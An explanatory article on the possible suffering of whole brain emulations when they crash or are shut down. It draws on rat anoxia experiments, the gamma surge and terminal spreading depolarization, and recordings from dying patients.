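# Shutting down brain emulations: crashes, abrupt halts and the evidence from dying brains

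## What it means to run and to stop a brain emulation

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying a particular brain, human or animal, into a computer. Scientists would scan the brain's structure in detail and use the scan to build a software model, called an emulation, that behaves essentially as the original does. Nobody has yet emulated a whole mammalian brain. If an emulation could feel, it might experience distress when it was switched off or crashed, just as dying animals and patients might. Hardly any research has examined this possibility directly, so most conclusions have to be inferred from brains that lost their blood or oxygen supply, patients who recovered, and the ways computer simulations stop.

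The standard account of brain emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. In that report, a model counts as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.

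### States, update rules and time steps

At any simulated moment an emulation consists of a very long set of numbers, its state. The numbers might give the voltage across each patch of each neuron, or the strength of each connection. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, name ion concentrations, receptor densities and phosphorylation patterns (the chemical tags that alter what proteins do) among the quantities that characterise the state of a real brain. The program applies an update rule to these numbers, which yields the state a moment later, and then applies the rule again. Sandberg and Bostrom write it this way:

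x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Here x is the state, I is the input from the senses, f is the rule that updates the state, and g is the function that computes the output O, such as commands to muscles, from the state. A second system simulates the first if it gives the same output for the same input, within a tolerance. It emulates the first if it also follows the same rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A copy of a brain can't be expected to match the original exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and small errors then grow until the two diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard: the model's errors must stay below the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

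The update rule is local, so builders need to know how each part responds to its neighbours but need to know little about why the whole brain works. If brain rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of those properties will produce the rhythms without anyone programming them in. The model should also reproduce what a brain does as it fails, provided it includes the parts that produce the failure.

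Zanichelli and colleagues ask for a time resolution of about a microsecond, or about a million updates per second of simulated time, the time that passes inside the emulation. Simulated time can pass at a different rate from clock time. According to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), a blog post on a supercomputer model of the mouse cortex, the machine took about 32 seconds to compute one second of activity. The rule f does not depend on clock time, so if the computer waited an hour between two updates, and the inputs waited too, the sequence of states would be the same. In a clean halt, all parts of the emulation stop updating at the same simulated moment, so there is no next state in which anything could hurt. An emulation can go through a dying process only if the program keeps updating at least some of it while something goes wrong.

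### Neurons, energy and the EEG

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 thousandths of a volt negative relative to the fluid around it. This voltage, called the membrane potential, exists because the cell holds much potassium and little sodium, while the fluid outside has the opposite mix. Signals from other neurons push the potential up or down. When it crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open, sodium rushes in, and the voltage swings upward for about a millisecond, which is called a spike, or action potential. The spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to a synapse, a junction where it triggers a small voltage change in the next cell (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Excitatory synapses make the next cell more likely to fire, and inhibitory ones make it less likely.

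Each spike lets a little sodium in and a little potassium out, and a protein in the membrane, the sodium–potassium pump, puts them back. The pump uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, for every three sodium ions it moves out and two potassium ions it moves in. Neurons make nearly all their ATP with oxygen and glucose from the blood, and store very little. When blood flow stops, the pumps slow down, and after some minutes the neurons lose their charge in a slow wave called terminal spreading depolarization.

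An EEG records the brain's electrical signals from the scalp or from electrodes on or in the brain. It picks up the summed currents of many neurons and cannot resolve single cells. Researchers sort its rhythms into frequency bands, whose borders vary slightly between laboratories: delta (below 4 cycles a second), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 13), beta (13 to about 25) and gamma (above that). Delta waves dominate deep sleep and many kinds of anaesthesia. Gamma activity often accompanies attention and perception in waking people, so the brief gamma surge seen in some dying brains has drawn much interest, but gamma rhythms alone do not prove that anyone is conscious. Researchers call a flat EEG, which shows no spontaneous activity in the recorded tissue, electrical silence or the isoelectric state.

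### How much detail a model contains

What an emulation can go through as it stops depends on what its state includes. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. Three of these levels matter most here, along with the connectome, the bare wiring map from which builders would start. The last column of the table shows what each level implies for a loss of energy.

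| Level of detail | What it includes | What a loss of energy would do |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring map only | Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | Nothing, since a map has no activity |
| Spiking network (level 4) | The above, plus the firing of neurons and the changing states of synapses | Nothing, since the model has no energy supply |
| Electrophysiology (level 5) | The above, plus membrane voltages, ion channels, ion concentrations and currents | Ion balances can run down if the modeller weakens the pumps by hand |
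| Metabolism (level 6) | The above, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites such as ATP | ATP can run out, and pumps that depend on it then fail |

A level 4 emulation could not suffocate. Cutting the power to its computer would stop the updates, but no simulated neuron would run short of anything. The emulation could still go wrong in other ways, for instance if half of it stopped while the other half kept firing. At level 6, a modeller could switch off the simulated energy supply and leave the program running, and the model might then die much as tissue does.

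Nobody knows which level a faithful emulation needs. An informal poll of experts at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap pointed to levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would need levels 8 or 9, where the model tracks the structure and location of protein complexes. Zanichelli and colleagues' more recent criteria for a "minimal brain emulation" cover seven properties: accurate wiring, the share of neurons included, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, neurons divided into compartments, interacting neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust whole circuits), and fine time resolution. Energy supply is not among them, so a model could meet all seven criteria without simulating ATP or its loss.

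### Fly, fish and mouse models

Among animals with legs, the fruit fly has the most fully mapped nervous system. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (September 2026) announced a complete wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Turning such a map into a running model takes a lot of guesswork, because the map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their strength or delay. The best-known attempt, by Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024), treats more than 127,000 fly neurons as identical units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. Its builders tuned only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. Even so, Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions that could be checked against experiments were correct. The model's neurons fire only when something stimulates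 them, so electrical silence, an alarming sign in a patient, is the model's resting state.

The release of the male fly map prompted hobbyists to hook fly models up to video games, and one Reddit user spoke of torture. Mineault answered that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. Lifelike movement can also mislead. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill, Bingni Brunton and two others at the University of Washington joined a roundworm's wiring to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The result walked like a fly, although roundworms have no legs. Whether an emulated animal thrashed or stayed calm during a shutdown would therefore be poor evidence of its inner state, unless its builders had also checked the model's internal workings.

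Researchers have made the most progress in recording brain activity in fish. They have imaged over 70,000 neurons, nearly the whole brain, in a single larval zebrafish, but at about one reading a second, which is far too slow to detect individual spikes. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from the same fish.

In mice the gap is much wider. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, announced that it and Japanese partners had simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. This is the model that ran about 32 times slower than real time. It tracks ion flows and membrane voltages, which is much finer detail than spikes alone. But a mouse brain has around 70 million neurons, most of them outside the cortex, and the largest piece whose wiring has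 been densely mapped is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 neurons. The simulation is therefore a composite built from databases of cell types and connections, and does not copy any particular mouse.

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts the first emulations of flies or fish larvae within years, but expects mice and humans to require enormous investment. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the start-up Eon has connected a fly model based on Shiu's to a simulated body and plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That schedule looks hard to reconcile with the available data. Zanichelli and colleagues see no current or easily foreseeable technology that could record all of a mouse's neurons at once, so a builder would have to infer most of their behaviour from structure.

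### Three ways a shutdown can be bad

Suppose someone had a faithful emulation of a mouse and wanted to turn it off. The mouse might suffer in the states the program computes between the first sign of trouble and the last update. It might also lose its future life, as any animal does when it dies painlessly in its sleep. If the operators restarted it, it might wake confused or in pain because the saved state was damaged or the world had changed since.

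In a computer, these harms can easily occur separately. An operator who deletes a sleeping emulation and all its copies causes it no distress, but takes away everything it would have experienced. A memory fault that scrambles part of a running emulation for a minute might be dreadful while it lasts. If the operators then go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state, the resumed run loses only what happened since the copy and has no memory of the fault. Whether that makes the bad minute matter less is an ethical question. *Great suffering software!*, an article on the bioethics news site BioEdge, raises another ethical question about deletion, which is whether an emulated animal is really dead if identical copies of it remain.

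Evidence from dying brains is mainly relevant to whether there is suffering during a shutdown. It can show which states a failing brain passes through and whether people who were revived remember them as painful. It is less relevant to the value of a lost future, which does not depend on what the last seconds were like.

### Treating an emulation as if it could feel

All of this assumes that an emulation might be able to suffer. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, proposes a rule for acting under that uncertainty, which he calls the principle of analogy. Under this rule, people should act as though an emulation might have whatever mental life its original has, and give it the same care. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes an example from the paper: anyone who thinks it cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail should see the same cruelty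 in someone who pinches the tail of an emulated mouse.

The principle also implies that a state in which a living animal would feel nothing is no special cause for alarm in its copy. Sandberg applied this to malfunctions in remarks carried by MacSurfer, saying that an emulation having the equivalent of an epileptic seizure is probably not conscious, though a model able to have one is getting close enough to a brain to be worrying. The same reasoning applies to shutdowns. If an emulated mouse's simulated energy supply fails while the program keeps running, the closest comparison is a mouse whose blood has stopped flowing. A clean halt has no exact biological counterpart, because no living brain stops everywhere at once. Anaesthesia and deep cooling come closer than suffocation, but both take time.

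A faithful emulation can suffer only if it can be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom trace the possibility of a conscious emulation to multiple realizability, the philosophical thesis that different physical systems can have the same mental state. They leave the question undecided and confine their roadmap mostly to brain activity and behaviour.

Some philosophers reject the assumption. They argue that a model of a brain in pain may only describe pain, just as a computer model of a storm makes nothing wet. They hold that consciousness comes from the causal powers of living tissue, and that a program does not acquire those powers by calculating what the tissue would do. Defenders of emulation reply that wetness depends on what a thing is made of, whereas pain may depend on how the parts of a system interact, which an emulation reproduces exactly. No experiment has settled the matter. An emulation's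 own report of pain would not settle it either, because a copy of a brain that reports pain will report it too, whether or not the copy feels anything. Sandberg's principle requires only that the defenders could be right, so anyone who is not certain that only living tissue can feel has to ask what an emulation's last states in a crash would be like.

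## Experiments on dying animals

In the late nineteenth century Richard Caton, the discoverer of the EEG, reported that as an animal bled to death, the electric currents in its cortex, the outer layer of the brain, rose considerably and then fell to zero. Later researchers found that a mammal's cortex goes through much the same sequence whenever it loses its oxygen or blood. Nothing changes for some seconds, and then there is a burst of fast activity, followed by large slow waves and then electrical silence. The terminal spreading depolarization, in which the neurons lose their charge, happens some time later. The whole sequence takes about two minutes in rats.

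This sequence is the best available guide to the states an emulation would pass through if its simulated energy supply failed while the program kept running.

### The order in which the cortex fails

In the review *Between life and death*, Charpier (2023) credits the division into phases to a 1961 study by Baumgartner and two colleagues, in which cats breathed pure nitrogen. The cats' EEG stayed normal at first, but within 10 to 20 seconds it showed the rhythms of an aroused animal, at 15 to 40 cycles a second. It then slowed to oscillations of 1 to 5 cycles a second before going flat. Other animals differ mainly in how quickly these changes happen. When hens breathed argon, their EEG waves grew larger after about 10 seconds, as the birds lost their posture, and disappeared after about a minute. Crayfish neurons starved of oxygen fired faster for the first few minutes and took 5 to 10 minutes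 to fall silent.

Carton-Leclercq, Carrion-Falgarona and colleagues (2023), in *Laminar organization of neocortical activities during systemic anoxia*, timed the phases in rats, using 42 adults across several sets of recordings. They anaesthetised the rats with isoflurane gas for surgery, then switched to sufentanil, a strong opioid, to keep them sedated. They also paralysed the rats with a muscle relaxant, so the rats needed a ventilator to breathe, and the researchers turned it off to cut off the oxygen. Electrodes recorded from the surface and all the layers of the cortical area that handles touch.

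Activity in the rats' brains stayed roughly normal for about 10 seconds. Fast rhythms, at 15 to 40 cycles a second, peaked at about 20 seconds, and slow waves peaked between 41 and 45 seconds. Silence began at 57 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 23 seconds across rats. The terminal depolarization reached the surface electrode at 128 seconds.

The fast activity, the slow waves and the silence each began at nearly the same time in every layer. Only the terminal depolarization had a clear starting point. It began in layer 5 in 16 of 24 runs and in layer 6, the deepest, in the other eight. It took about nine seconds to cross the thickness of the cortex. Neurons in layer 5 fire more than those nearer the surface, so they may run out of energy sooner. Because a small patch of cortex fails as a unit for most of the dying process, it is poor evidence of what would happen if half of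 an emulation stopped while the other half kept running.

The timing may be less even across the whole brain. In brain slices kept alive in a dish, the pumps in neurons from the cortex fail sooner than those in neurons from the brainstem, which controls breathing and heartbeat. In asphyxiated rats, however, the pupils opened fully and stopped reacting just as the terminal depolarization crossed the cortex, which suggests that at least part of the brainstem had failed by then. Charpier thinks that only recordings from many sites at once will show the order in which regions fail.

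### Why activity rises before it stops

A brain short of energy can become more active, largely because its neurons release more transmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. In slices of cortex, a neuron that loses its oxygen receives a barrage of small excitatory and inhibitory currents within the first minute, at up to 300 a second. Tetrodotoxin, a poison that prevents spikes, does not stop the barrage, so the lack of oxygen must cause transmitter release without needing neurons to fire. In Charpier's account, glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, first builds up outside the cells. This probably raises the level of calcium inside them, and calcium triggers the release of more transmitter.

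Schramm, Carton-Leclercq and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying neuronal correlates of dying and resuscitation in a model of reversible brain anoxia*, found something similar in living rats by recording from inside single neurons during asphyxia. In the fast phase, the membrane potential rose repeatedly, setting off rhythmic spikes. Each rise consisted of smaller ripples, at 100 to 140 per second, shaped like synaptic signals.

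Carton-Leclercq and colleagues followed five layer 5 neurons through the same phases. The neurons' average firing rate rose from about 9 spikes a second to about 18 for some 13 seconds, fell to 1.5 during the slow waves, and reached zero in the silent phase. During the surge, their membrane potential was only about 2.5 millivolts above normal, so the pumps must still have been working, and the cells were still charged and able to signal.

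This account is incomplete. In healthy rodents, gamma rhythms use almost as much oxygen as epileptic activity, so a cortex deprived of oxygen can hardly sustain them. Charpier suspects that another, unidentified mechanism contributes to the surge.

The slow waves seem to depend on a type of potassium channel that opens when ATP runs low. Potassium then leaves the neuron, which makes its interior more negative and the cell harder to fire. Tolbutamide, a drug that blocks these channels, suppressed the slow rhythm in slices of entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory. One hypothesis is that the open channels lower the neurons' voltage while excitatory signals between them raise it again, so that voltage slowly rises and falls across the whole network.

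The cortex falls silent when its synapses stop releasing transmitter. Less calcium enters the output terminals, some spikes may fail to reach them, and a substance called adenosine accumulates and suppresses release further. Without input, and with their potassium channels open, the neurons stay below their firing threshold. A large dose of a barbiturate can also silence the cortex, but it works by strengthening inhibition, takes 5 to 35 minutes, and leaves the neurons able to respond to signals from the senses.

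A model could therefore include ATP and pumps and still not reproduce how a brain dies. If its builders left out the effect of low oxygen on transmitter release, it would lack the main known cause of the surge. Without the ATP-sensitive potassium channels, it might not produce the slow waves.

### The terminal depolarization

Neurons in the cortex stay polarized for a while after their electrical activity stops. In rats studied by Carton-Leclercq and colleagues, about 70 seconds passed between the start of this silence and the terminal depolarization. By that point ATP has fallen to 13–18% of its normal level, and the pumps can't keep up with the ions leaking through the membrane. Potassium builds up outside the neurons and raises their voltage, which opens more channels and raises the voltage further.

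During spreading depolarization, potassium in the fluid around the neurons rises from about 3 to 60 millimoles per litre and sodium falls from 145 to 60, according to *The Critical Role of Spreading Depolarizations in Early Brain Injury* (Andrew, Hartings and colleagues, 2022), a review by 16 specialists. The depolarization moves through the tissue at 1 to 9 millimetres a minute. Water follows the ions into the cells, which swell; in slices of mouse cortex, the cell bodies grew by 37%. Once the depolarization is complete, the neurons can no longer fire or respond to input.

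Carton-Leclercq and colleagues tested whether failure of the sodium–potassium pump was enough to cause the terminal depolarization. They injected ouabain, a poison that blocks the pump, into single layers of the cortex while the rats still had oxygen. Each injection set off a wave that started near the needle and did not differ significantly from the terminal depolarization in size, steepness or speed. But Andrew and colleagues point out that nobody knows which channel carries the main current, or exactly how pump failure opens it.

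This event, nicknamed the wave of death, arrives in a cortex that has been silent for more than a minute, so it may not be the worst moment of dying, as its name suggests. The silence is not completely unbroken, because in slices the neurons fire a short burst of spikes as they depolarize, but they soon become unable to fire. If feeling depends on organised activity in the cortex, the period before the silence, roughly the first minute in rats, matters much more than the wave.

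### The gamma surge in rats

The fast phase attracted wide attention when Borjigin, Lee and colleagues published *Surge of neurophysiological coherence and connectivity in the dying brain* (2013). Earlier rodent studies, covered in the 2023 review *What happens in the brain when we die*, had already found gamma bursts after decapitation and after a loss of blood flow. But Borjigin's team could compare the dying brain with the same brain awake, because they placed electrodes over the frontal, parietal and visual cortex of nine rats and recorded from them awake, then under the anaesthetics ketamine and xylazine, and then as they died. National Geographic's *In Dying Brains, Signs of Heightened Consciousness* (2013) describes two methods of killing, an injection that stopped the heart and a fatal dose of carbon dioxide.

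The surge came within 30 seconds of cardiac arrest. According to *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience*, a critique of the conclusions people have drawn from it, the surge began at about 10 seconds, lasted up to 20, and had a main frequency of about 40 cycles a second. National Geographic reports that low gamma waves grew stronger in all nine rats while most other rhythms faded, and that they became twice as synchronised across the brain as during waking or anaesthesia. The timing of the gamma waves also became more closely linked to that of the slower theta and alpha waves. Borjigin and colleagues concluded that a dying brain can produce "neural correlates of heightened conscious processing". The rats could not report any experience, so the recordings show only that the correlates were present.

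Lee, Lee and colleagues looked for a similar surge in 16 rats that died more gradually (*Neural Correlates of Consciousness at Near-Electrocerebral Silence in an Asphyxial Cardiac Arrest Model*, 2017). They anaesthetised the animals with isoflurane, reduced the dose for two minutes, then gave none for three more, until the cortex was fully active again. A drug kept the rats from moving. The researchers then turned off the ventilator and clamped its tube.

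Their main measure was coherence, which indicates how steadily two parts of the brain keep time with each other. If θ(t) is the difference in phase between two recordings at moment t, and N is the number of moments, then

coherence = (1/N) × |Σ e^(iθ(t))|

The result is 1 if the difference never changes and close to 0 if it drifts at random, regardless of how strong the signals are.

The strength of the rats' brain signals held steady for about 29 seconds, collapsed over the next 5, and then stayed just above electrical silence for another 13. Those last 13 seconds would look flat to a clinician using standard settings. But during that time the coherence between the left and right frontal cortex rose in 15 of the 16 rats, at frequencies of 13 to 39 cycles a second, although the power of the frontal rhythms did not rise. The remaining fast activity had shifted towards the visual cortex at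 the back of the brain, which also happens in dreams, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the rats may still have been processing information consciously.

Coherence between two very faint signals is hard to interpret because both electrodes may be picking up the same signal from another source. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the coherence they measured after silence began to the heart's electrical signal leaking into the brain recordings. They treat the earlier rise as brain activity, but leakage could have contributed to it too.

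| Experiment | Drugs at the time of death | How the oxygen failed | Fast activity | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borjigin and colleagues, 9 rats | Ketamine and xylazine | Injection that stopped the heart, or carbon dioxide | Gamma power and coherence rose above waking levels from about 10 seconds | About 30 to 60 seconds |
| Lee and colleagues, 16 rats | Isoflurane, stopped 3 minutes earlier; a paralysing drug | Ventilator off and tube clamped | Frontal coherence rose from about 34 to 47 seconds; frontal power did not | About 47 seconds |
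| Carton-Leclercq and colleagues, 42 rats | Sufentanil; a paralysing drug | Ventilator off | Relative power at 15 to 40 cycles a second peaked at about 20 seconds | About 57 seconds |

These experiments measure time from different events. Borjigin Lab's *Could a final surge in brain activity after death explain near death experiences?* states that the team took the last regular heartbeat as the moment of death. In the ventilator experiments, the heart kept beating and the blood still held some oxygen. In Lee's rats, circulation failed at 153 seconds, well after the cortex had fallen silent. The experiments also differ in their drugs and methods of analysis, so it isn't clear why gamma power rose above waking levels in one while frontal power did not rise in another. The rise in power is less well established than the order of the phases.

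### The brain's effect on the dying heart

Borjigin's laboratory then studied asphyxia. Li, Mabrouk and colleagues (2015), in *Asphyxia-activated corticocardiac signaling accelerates onset of cardiac arrest*, recorded from the brains and hearts of rats as they asphyxiated and measured the transmitters in the cortex. Release of many transmitters rose immediately. Connections between parts of the cortex, measured by how closely their signals followed each other, grew stronger and stayed that way. After a delay, the signals of the cortex and the heart also became linked.

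The team then blocked the nerve signals that run from the brain to the heart. Although the rats still had no oxygen, their hearts took longer to reach ventricular fibrillation, a quivering that pumps no blood, and their cortex stayed active for longer. The brain's reaction had evidently been speeding up the animals' deaths.

A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Adrenergic Blockade Bi-directionally and Asymmetrically Alters Functional Brain-Heart Communication*, divides this reaction into two stages. Carbon dioxide immediately aroused the brain, and within the first minute the heart slowed and then briefly recovered. The researchers detected no electrical link between the cortex and the heart during this time, but a strong link appeared later and lasted until the heart stopped producing a signal. They suggest that the early stage is part of a survival reflex and that the later, harmful stage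 begins when this reflex fails.

The immediate arousal and surge of neurotransmitters in these animals would fit with alarm, although neither measures fear. Some of what a dying brain goes through also depends on its body. An emulation with no simulated heart, whose energy supply followed a schedule set by the modeller, could not speed up its own death in this way, and might pass through the same phases at a different pace.

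### Anaesthetised and paralysed animals

Nobody can tell from these recordings whether the rats suffered. Borjigin's animals had ketamine and xylazine in their blood when their hearts stopped, so they could have experienced something only if the surge overcame the anaesthetic. Carton-Leclercq and colleagues used sufentanil, which relieves pain but leaves cortical activity that resembles waking. Lee's rats were probably the closest to being awake, but they were paralysed, so they couldn't have struggled even if they were distressed.

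The drugs weaken conclusions about the order of events much less. Charpier argues that anaesthetics hardly affect the sequence, because it follows from the loss of energy and does not depend on what the brain was doing beforehand. Brain activity progresses towards silence in a similar way under quite different drugs, which supports this. However, Charpier's review notes that the timing differed, with the terminal depolarization coming about 50 seconds after decapitation in awake rats but after about 80 in anaesthetised ones.

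For a fully awake animal, the short interval before the EEG changes could be one of the worst parts. Its cortex would still be working normally, so it could feel the effects of suffocation as clearly as anything else. Much of the feeling of suffocation comes from carbon dioxide building up in the blood. An emulation that lost its simulated energy supply but had no simulated lungs or blood gases would lack that feeling, and the first seconds might feel like any others. An emulation with a detailed body might experience them much as the animal would.

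### Recovery after silence

The changes can be reversed long after the cortex has gone silent. Schramm and colleagues restored their rats' oxygen two to four minutes after cutting it off, when the terminal depolarization was already under way. In about 60% of cases the neurons slowly regained their charge, and as they did, a small, slow wave appeared on the surface of the cortex, which the researchers named the wave of resuscitation. The neurons then became excitable again, signals returned to the synapses, spikes and EEG rhythms followed, and the pupils shrank to their usual size after about 20 minutes.

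Carton-Leclercq and colleagues restored the oxygen sooner, between 4 and 13 seconds after the terminal depolarization appeared, and activity returned in 46 of 49 runs. In the other three, the heart stopped within a few minutes. The earlier rescue may explain why they did better than Schramm's team. Surface activity took about an hour to regain full strength. Eleven of the rats went through the procedure twice, at least 80 minutes apart, and the terminal depolarization had similar properties the second time.

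Recovery only partly reversed the sequence. The terminal depolarization had spread from the deep layers, but the recharging could begin at any depth and followed no path. Carton-Leclercq and colleagues suggest that each spot recovers according to local conditions, such as how active its pumps are.

How long neurons can survive without their charge depends on the circumstances. In one set of brain slices, nearly half the neurons of layer 4 survived a loss of oxygen lasting less than 10 minutes, and the share fell by about 2% with each further minute. Andrew and colleagues report that after a stroke, all the neurons in the worst-affected area can survive if blood flow returns within about 15 minutes, even though they have been depolarized the whole time. After cardiac arrest, when the flow stops completely, neurons start to die after about five minutes. Even neurons that recover their charge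 may die minutes or hours later, because pumping the ions back takes so much energy.

A cortex can be active and still be damaged. Carton-Leclercq and colleagues killed their rats at the end of the recordings, so they did not find out whether the animals would have behaved normally or remembered what they had learned. Charpier treats the wave of resuscitation as a sign that activity will return, with or without lasting damage.

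Electrical silence would therefore be an unreliable sign that an emulation's energy failure was over. If the program kept running and someone restored the simulated energy supply, the model might also recharge and go through a recovery phase, during which its states could be confused or unpleasant. Resuming from a checkpoint saved before the failure would avoid those states, but a model resumed from a checkpoint saved during the silence would still have to recover.

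### Death as a process

Doctors and courts usually treat death as an event with a definite time, such as the last heartbeat. Charpier instead proposes a model that combines a gradual process with two recognisable events, the terminal depolarization and the wave of resuscitation. The model also includes "twilight zones", periods in which the outcome is still open. The first runs from the loss of oxygen to the terminal depolarization. The second begins with an attempt at resuscitation and ends either in recovery, marked by the wave of resuscitation, or in irreversible damage, for which there is no marker.

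The main evidence for this comes from comparing the rats that recovered with those that did not. Both groups' brains went through the same early phases, and their terminal depolarization looked the same. No recording showed in advance which animals would live. There must be a point of no return, but nobody can yet say when a brain has reached it. Charpier described death as "a process that takes its time" in a statement from the Paris Brain Institute, where the work took place.

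Charpier thinks consciousness probably disappears before the cortex falls silent, while neurons are still processing information in a degraded way. The hens that lost their posture well before their EEG went flat fit this view, although an animal can collapse before it loses consciousness. If Charpier is right, and the emulation failed on the same timescale as a rat's brain, any distress caused by a simulated energy failure would occur within about the first minute of simulated time. On a machine that ran 32 times slower than real time, as the simulation of the mouse cortex did, that minute would take about half an hour, giving an operator time to notice the failure and halt the run cleanly.

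## Recordings from dying patients

Neurosurgeons sometimes leave electrodes on or in the brain of a severely injured patient for several days to watch for further damage. If the patient has no hope of recovery and the family agrees to end life support, the electrodes can keep recording until after the heart stops. In these recordings, the human cortex falls silent and then loses its charge, much as a rat's does. Electrodes on the scalp have also picked up bursts of gamma activity in some dying patients. Researchers disagree about whether these bursts come from the brain and what they would mean if they did.

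### Silence and depolarization in nine patients

*Terminal Spreading Depolarization and Electrical Silence in Death of Human Cerebral Cortex* (Dreier, Major and colleagues, 2018) describes nine patients in Berlin and Cincinnati. Three had bled around the brain from a burst artery, one had had a massive stroke, and five had severe head injuries. The patients with bleeding or a stroke had a strip of six electrodes, a centimetre apart, on the surface of the cortex. Those with head injuries had a probe in the frontal lobe with eight electrodes, 2.2 millimetres apart. After doctors removed the breathing tube, the patients' circulation took a median of 23 minutes to stop completely, and in one case 101 minutes.

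In eight of the nine patients, spontaneous activity vanished from all the electrodes at once. Dreier and colleagues call this nonspreading depression, because the loss of activity does not spread through the tissue. Three patients also had scalp electrodes, which showed activity stopping at the same time throughout the hemisphere. By then blood pressure had dropped to about 25 millimetres of mercury, less than a third of a healthy value, and blood flow in the brain, measured in four patients, had fallen to 16% of its earlier level. In the three patients whose breathing was recorded, it stopped together with the cortical activity. The brainstem centres that drive breathing may therefore have failed at about the same time as the cortex.

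Electrical activity in the cortex stopped while oxygen levels there were still falling steeply. This timing fits a proposal that neurons or their supporting cells sense the fall and shut down activity early, which saves energy.

The terminal depolarization came next. In the six patients for whom the researchers could time both events, it started 13 to 266 seconds after the silence began. The median is about 75 seconds, close to the 70 seconds in Carton-Leclercq and colleagues' rats. The longest delay is the least certain, because that patient's signals were small and showed no clear spread from one electrode to the next. Without it, the range is 13 to 106 seconds.

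The heartbeat was a poor guide to when the cortex fell silent and depolarized. In one man, the pressure inside the skull rose so high that blood could hardly enter, and both changes happened more than three hours before doctors removed the breathing tube. In other patients, the heart kept producing weak electrical signals for several minutes after the depolarization began.

One woman's cortex was silent well before she died, because doctors had given her thiopental, a barbiturate, to lower the pressure in her skull. When her circulation stopped some hours later, the depolarization still occurred. Her case shows that a cortex already silenced by a drug can go through energy failure without the bursts of activity that might otherwise come first.

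None of the nine brains was healthy, and the researchers did not analyse the recordings blind. But the events happened in the same order as in animals whose brains were healthy until the experiment, so injury is unlikely to explain the order.

### When the wave itself causes the silence

The order was different in one patient, a 78-year-old woman with bleeding in both frontal lobes and failing liver, kidneys and lungs. Seven minutes before her circulation stopped, a depolarization began at one electrode while the cortex was still active. It silenced the tissue there, then spread to the other electrodes. While it was still spreading, the loss of blood flow silenced all the remaining activity at once, so she counts among the eight patients with nonspreading depression.

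Her cortex had already recovered from 13 such waves during her illness. Dreier and colleagues think the last one started at the edge of an earlier bleed and became terminal only because her circulation failed before the tissue could recharge.

A case report from the same year, *Terminal spreading depolarizations causing electrocortical silencing prior to clinical brain death* (2018), describes a 57-year-old woman whose brain died nine days after an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, burst. Her oxygen fell in repeated, worsening episodes, accompanied by a series of depolarizations. These waves caused the final electrical silence, and the last one left the tissue without its charge for more than seven hours, far longer than a wave takes to pass any one point. All this happened before her heart and lungs failed. Dreier, Lemale and colleagues (2024), in *Similarities in the Electrographic Patterns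 of Delayed Cerebral Infarction and Brain Death*, compare deaths of this kind to a stroke that develops slowly, except that the damage affects the whole brain instead of one region.

In both women, part of the cortex failed while the rest still worked. Neither could describe it, but a short-lived wave of the same kind probably underlies migraine aura, the moving disturbance of vision or touch that comes before some headaches and is usually more strange than painful. According to *Migraine aura, a predictor of near-death experiences in a crowdsourced study*, the aura presumably arises because the wave suppresses normal activity as it passes, and people perceive the wave only if it crosses certain regions. People can therefore feel a depolarization that moves through an active cortex, but they probably can't feel one that arrives after the cortex has gone silent.

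An emulation would be more likely to go through something like an aura if its simulated energy ran out in one region before the others. If the supply failed evenly, the whole cortex might go quiet before any wave began.

### Bursts of fast activity

The first reports of a surge of brain activity in dying people came from simple bedside monitors. Anaesthetists use these devices to judge how deeply a patient is sedated. They convert the signal from a few forehead electrodes into a number from 0 to 100. In 2009 Chawla and colleagues described seven terminally ill patients whose readings jumped after they lost their blood pressure. The spikes lasted 30 to 80 seconds, according to *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience*, and reached levels normally seen in conscious people, according to *What happens in the brain when we die*. The raw signal was available for only one patient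 and contained gamma activity, but it is unknown whether the other six spikes did too.

Chawla's group suggested that the neurons set off a surge of fast signals as they lost their charge. Dreier and colleagues' recordings make this unlikely, because this depolarization usually came after the cortex had fallen silent.

The same group later studied 35 patients. None of the seven who were already brain-dead had a surge, but 13 of the other 28 did. In a separate study of three patients, the monitor readings roughly doubled within minutes after life support ended, peaking at 83, 84 and 95. A reading above 90 normally means that a person can respond, so either the patient who reached 95 was close to waking or the monitor was picking up something other than brain activity.

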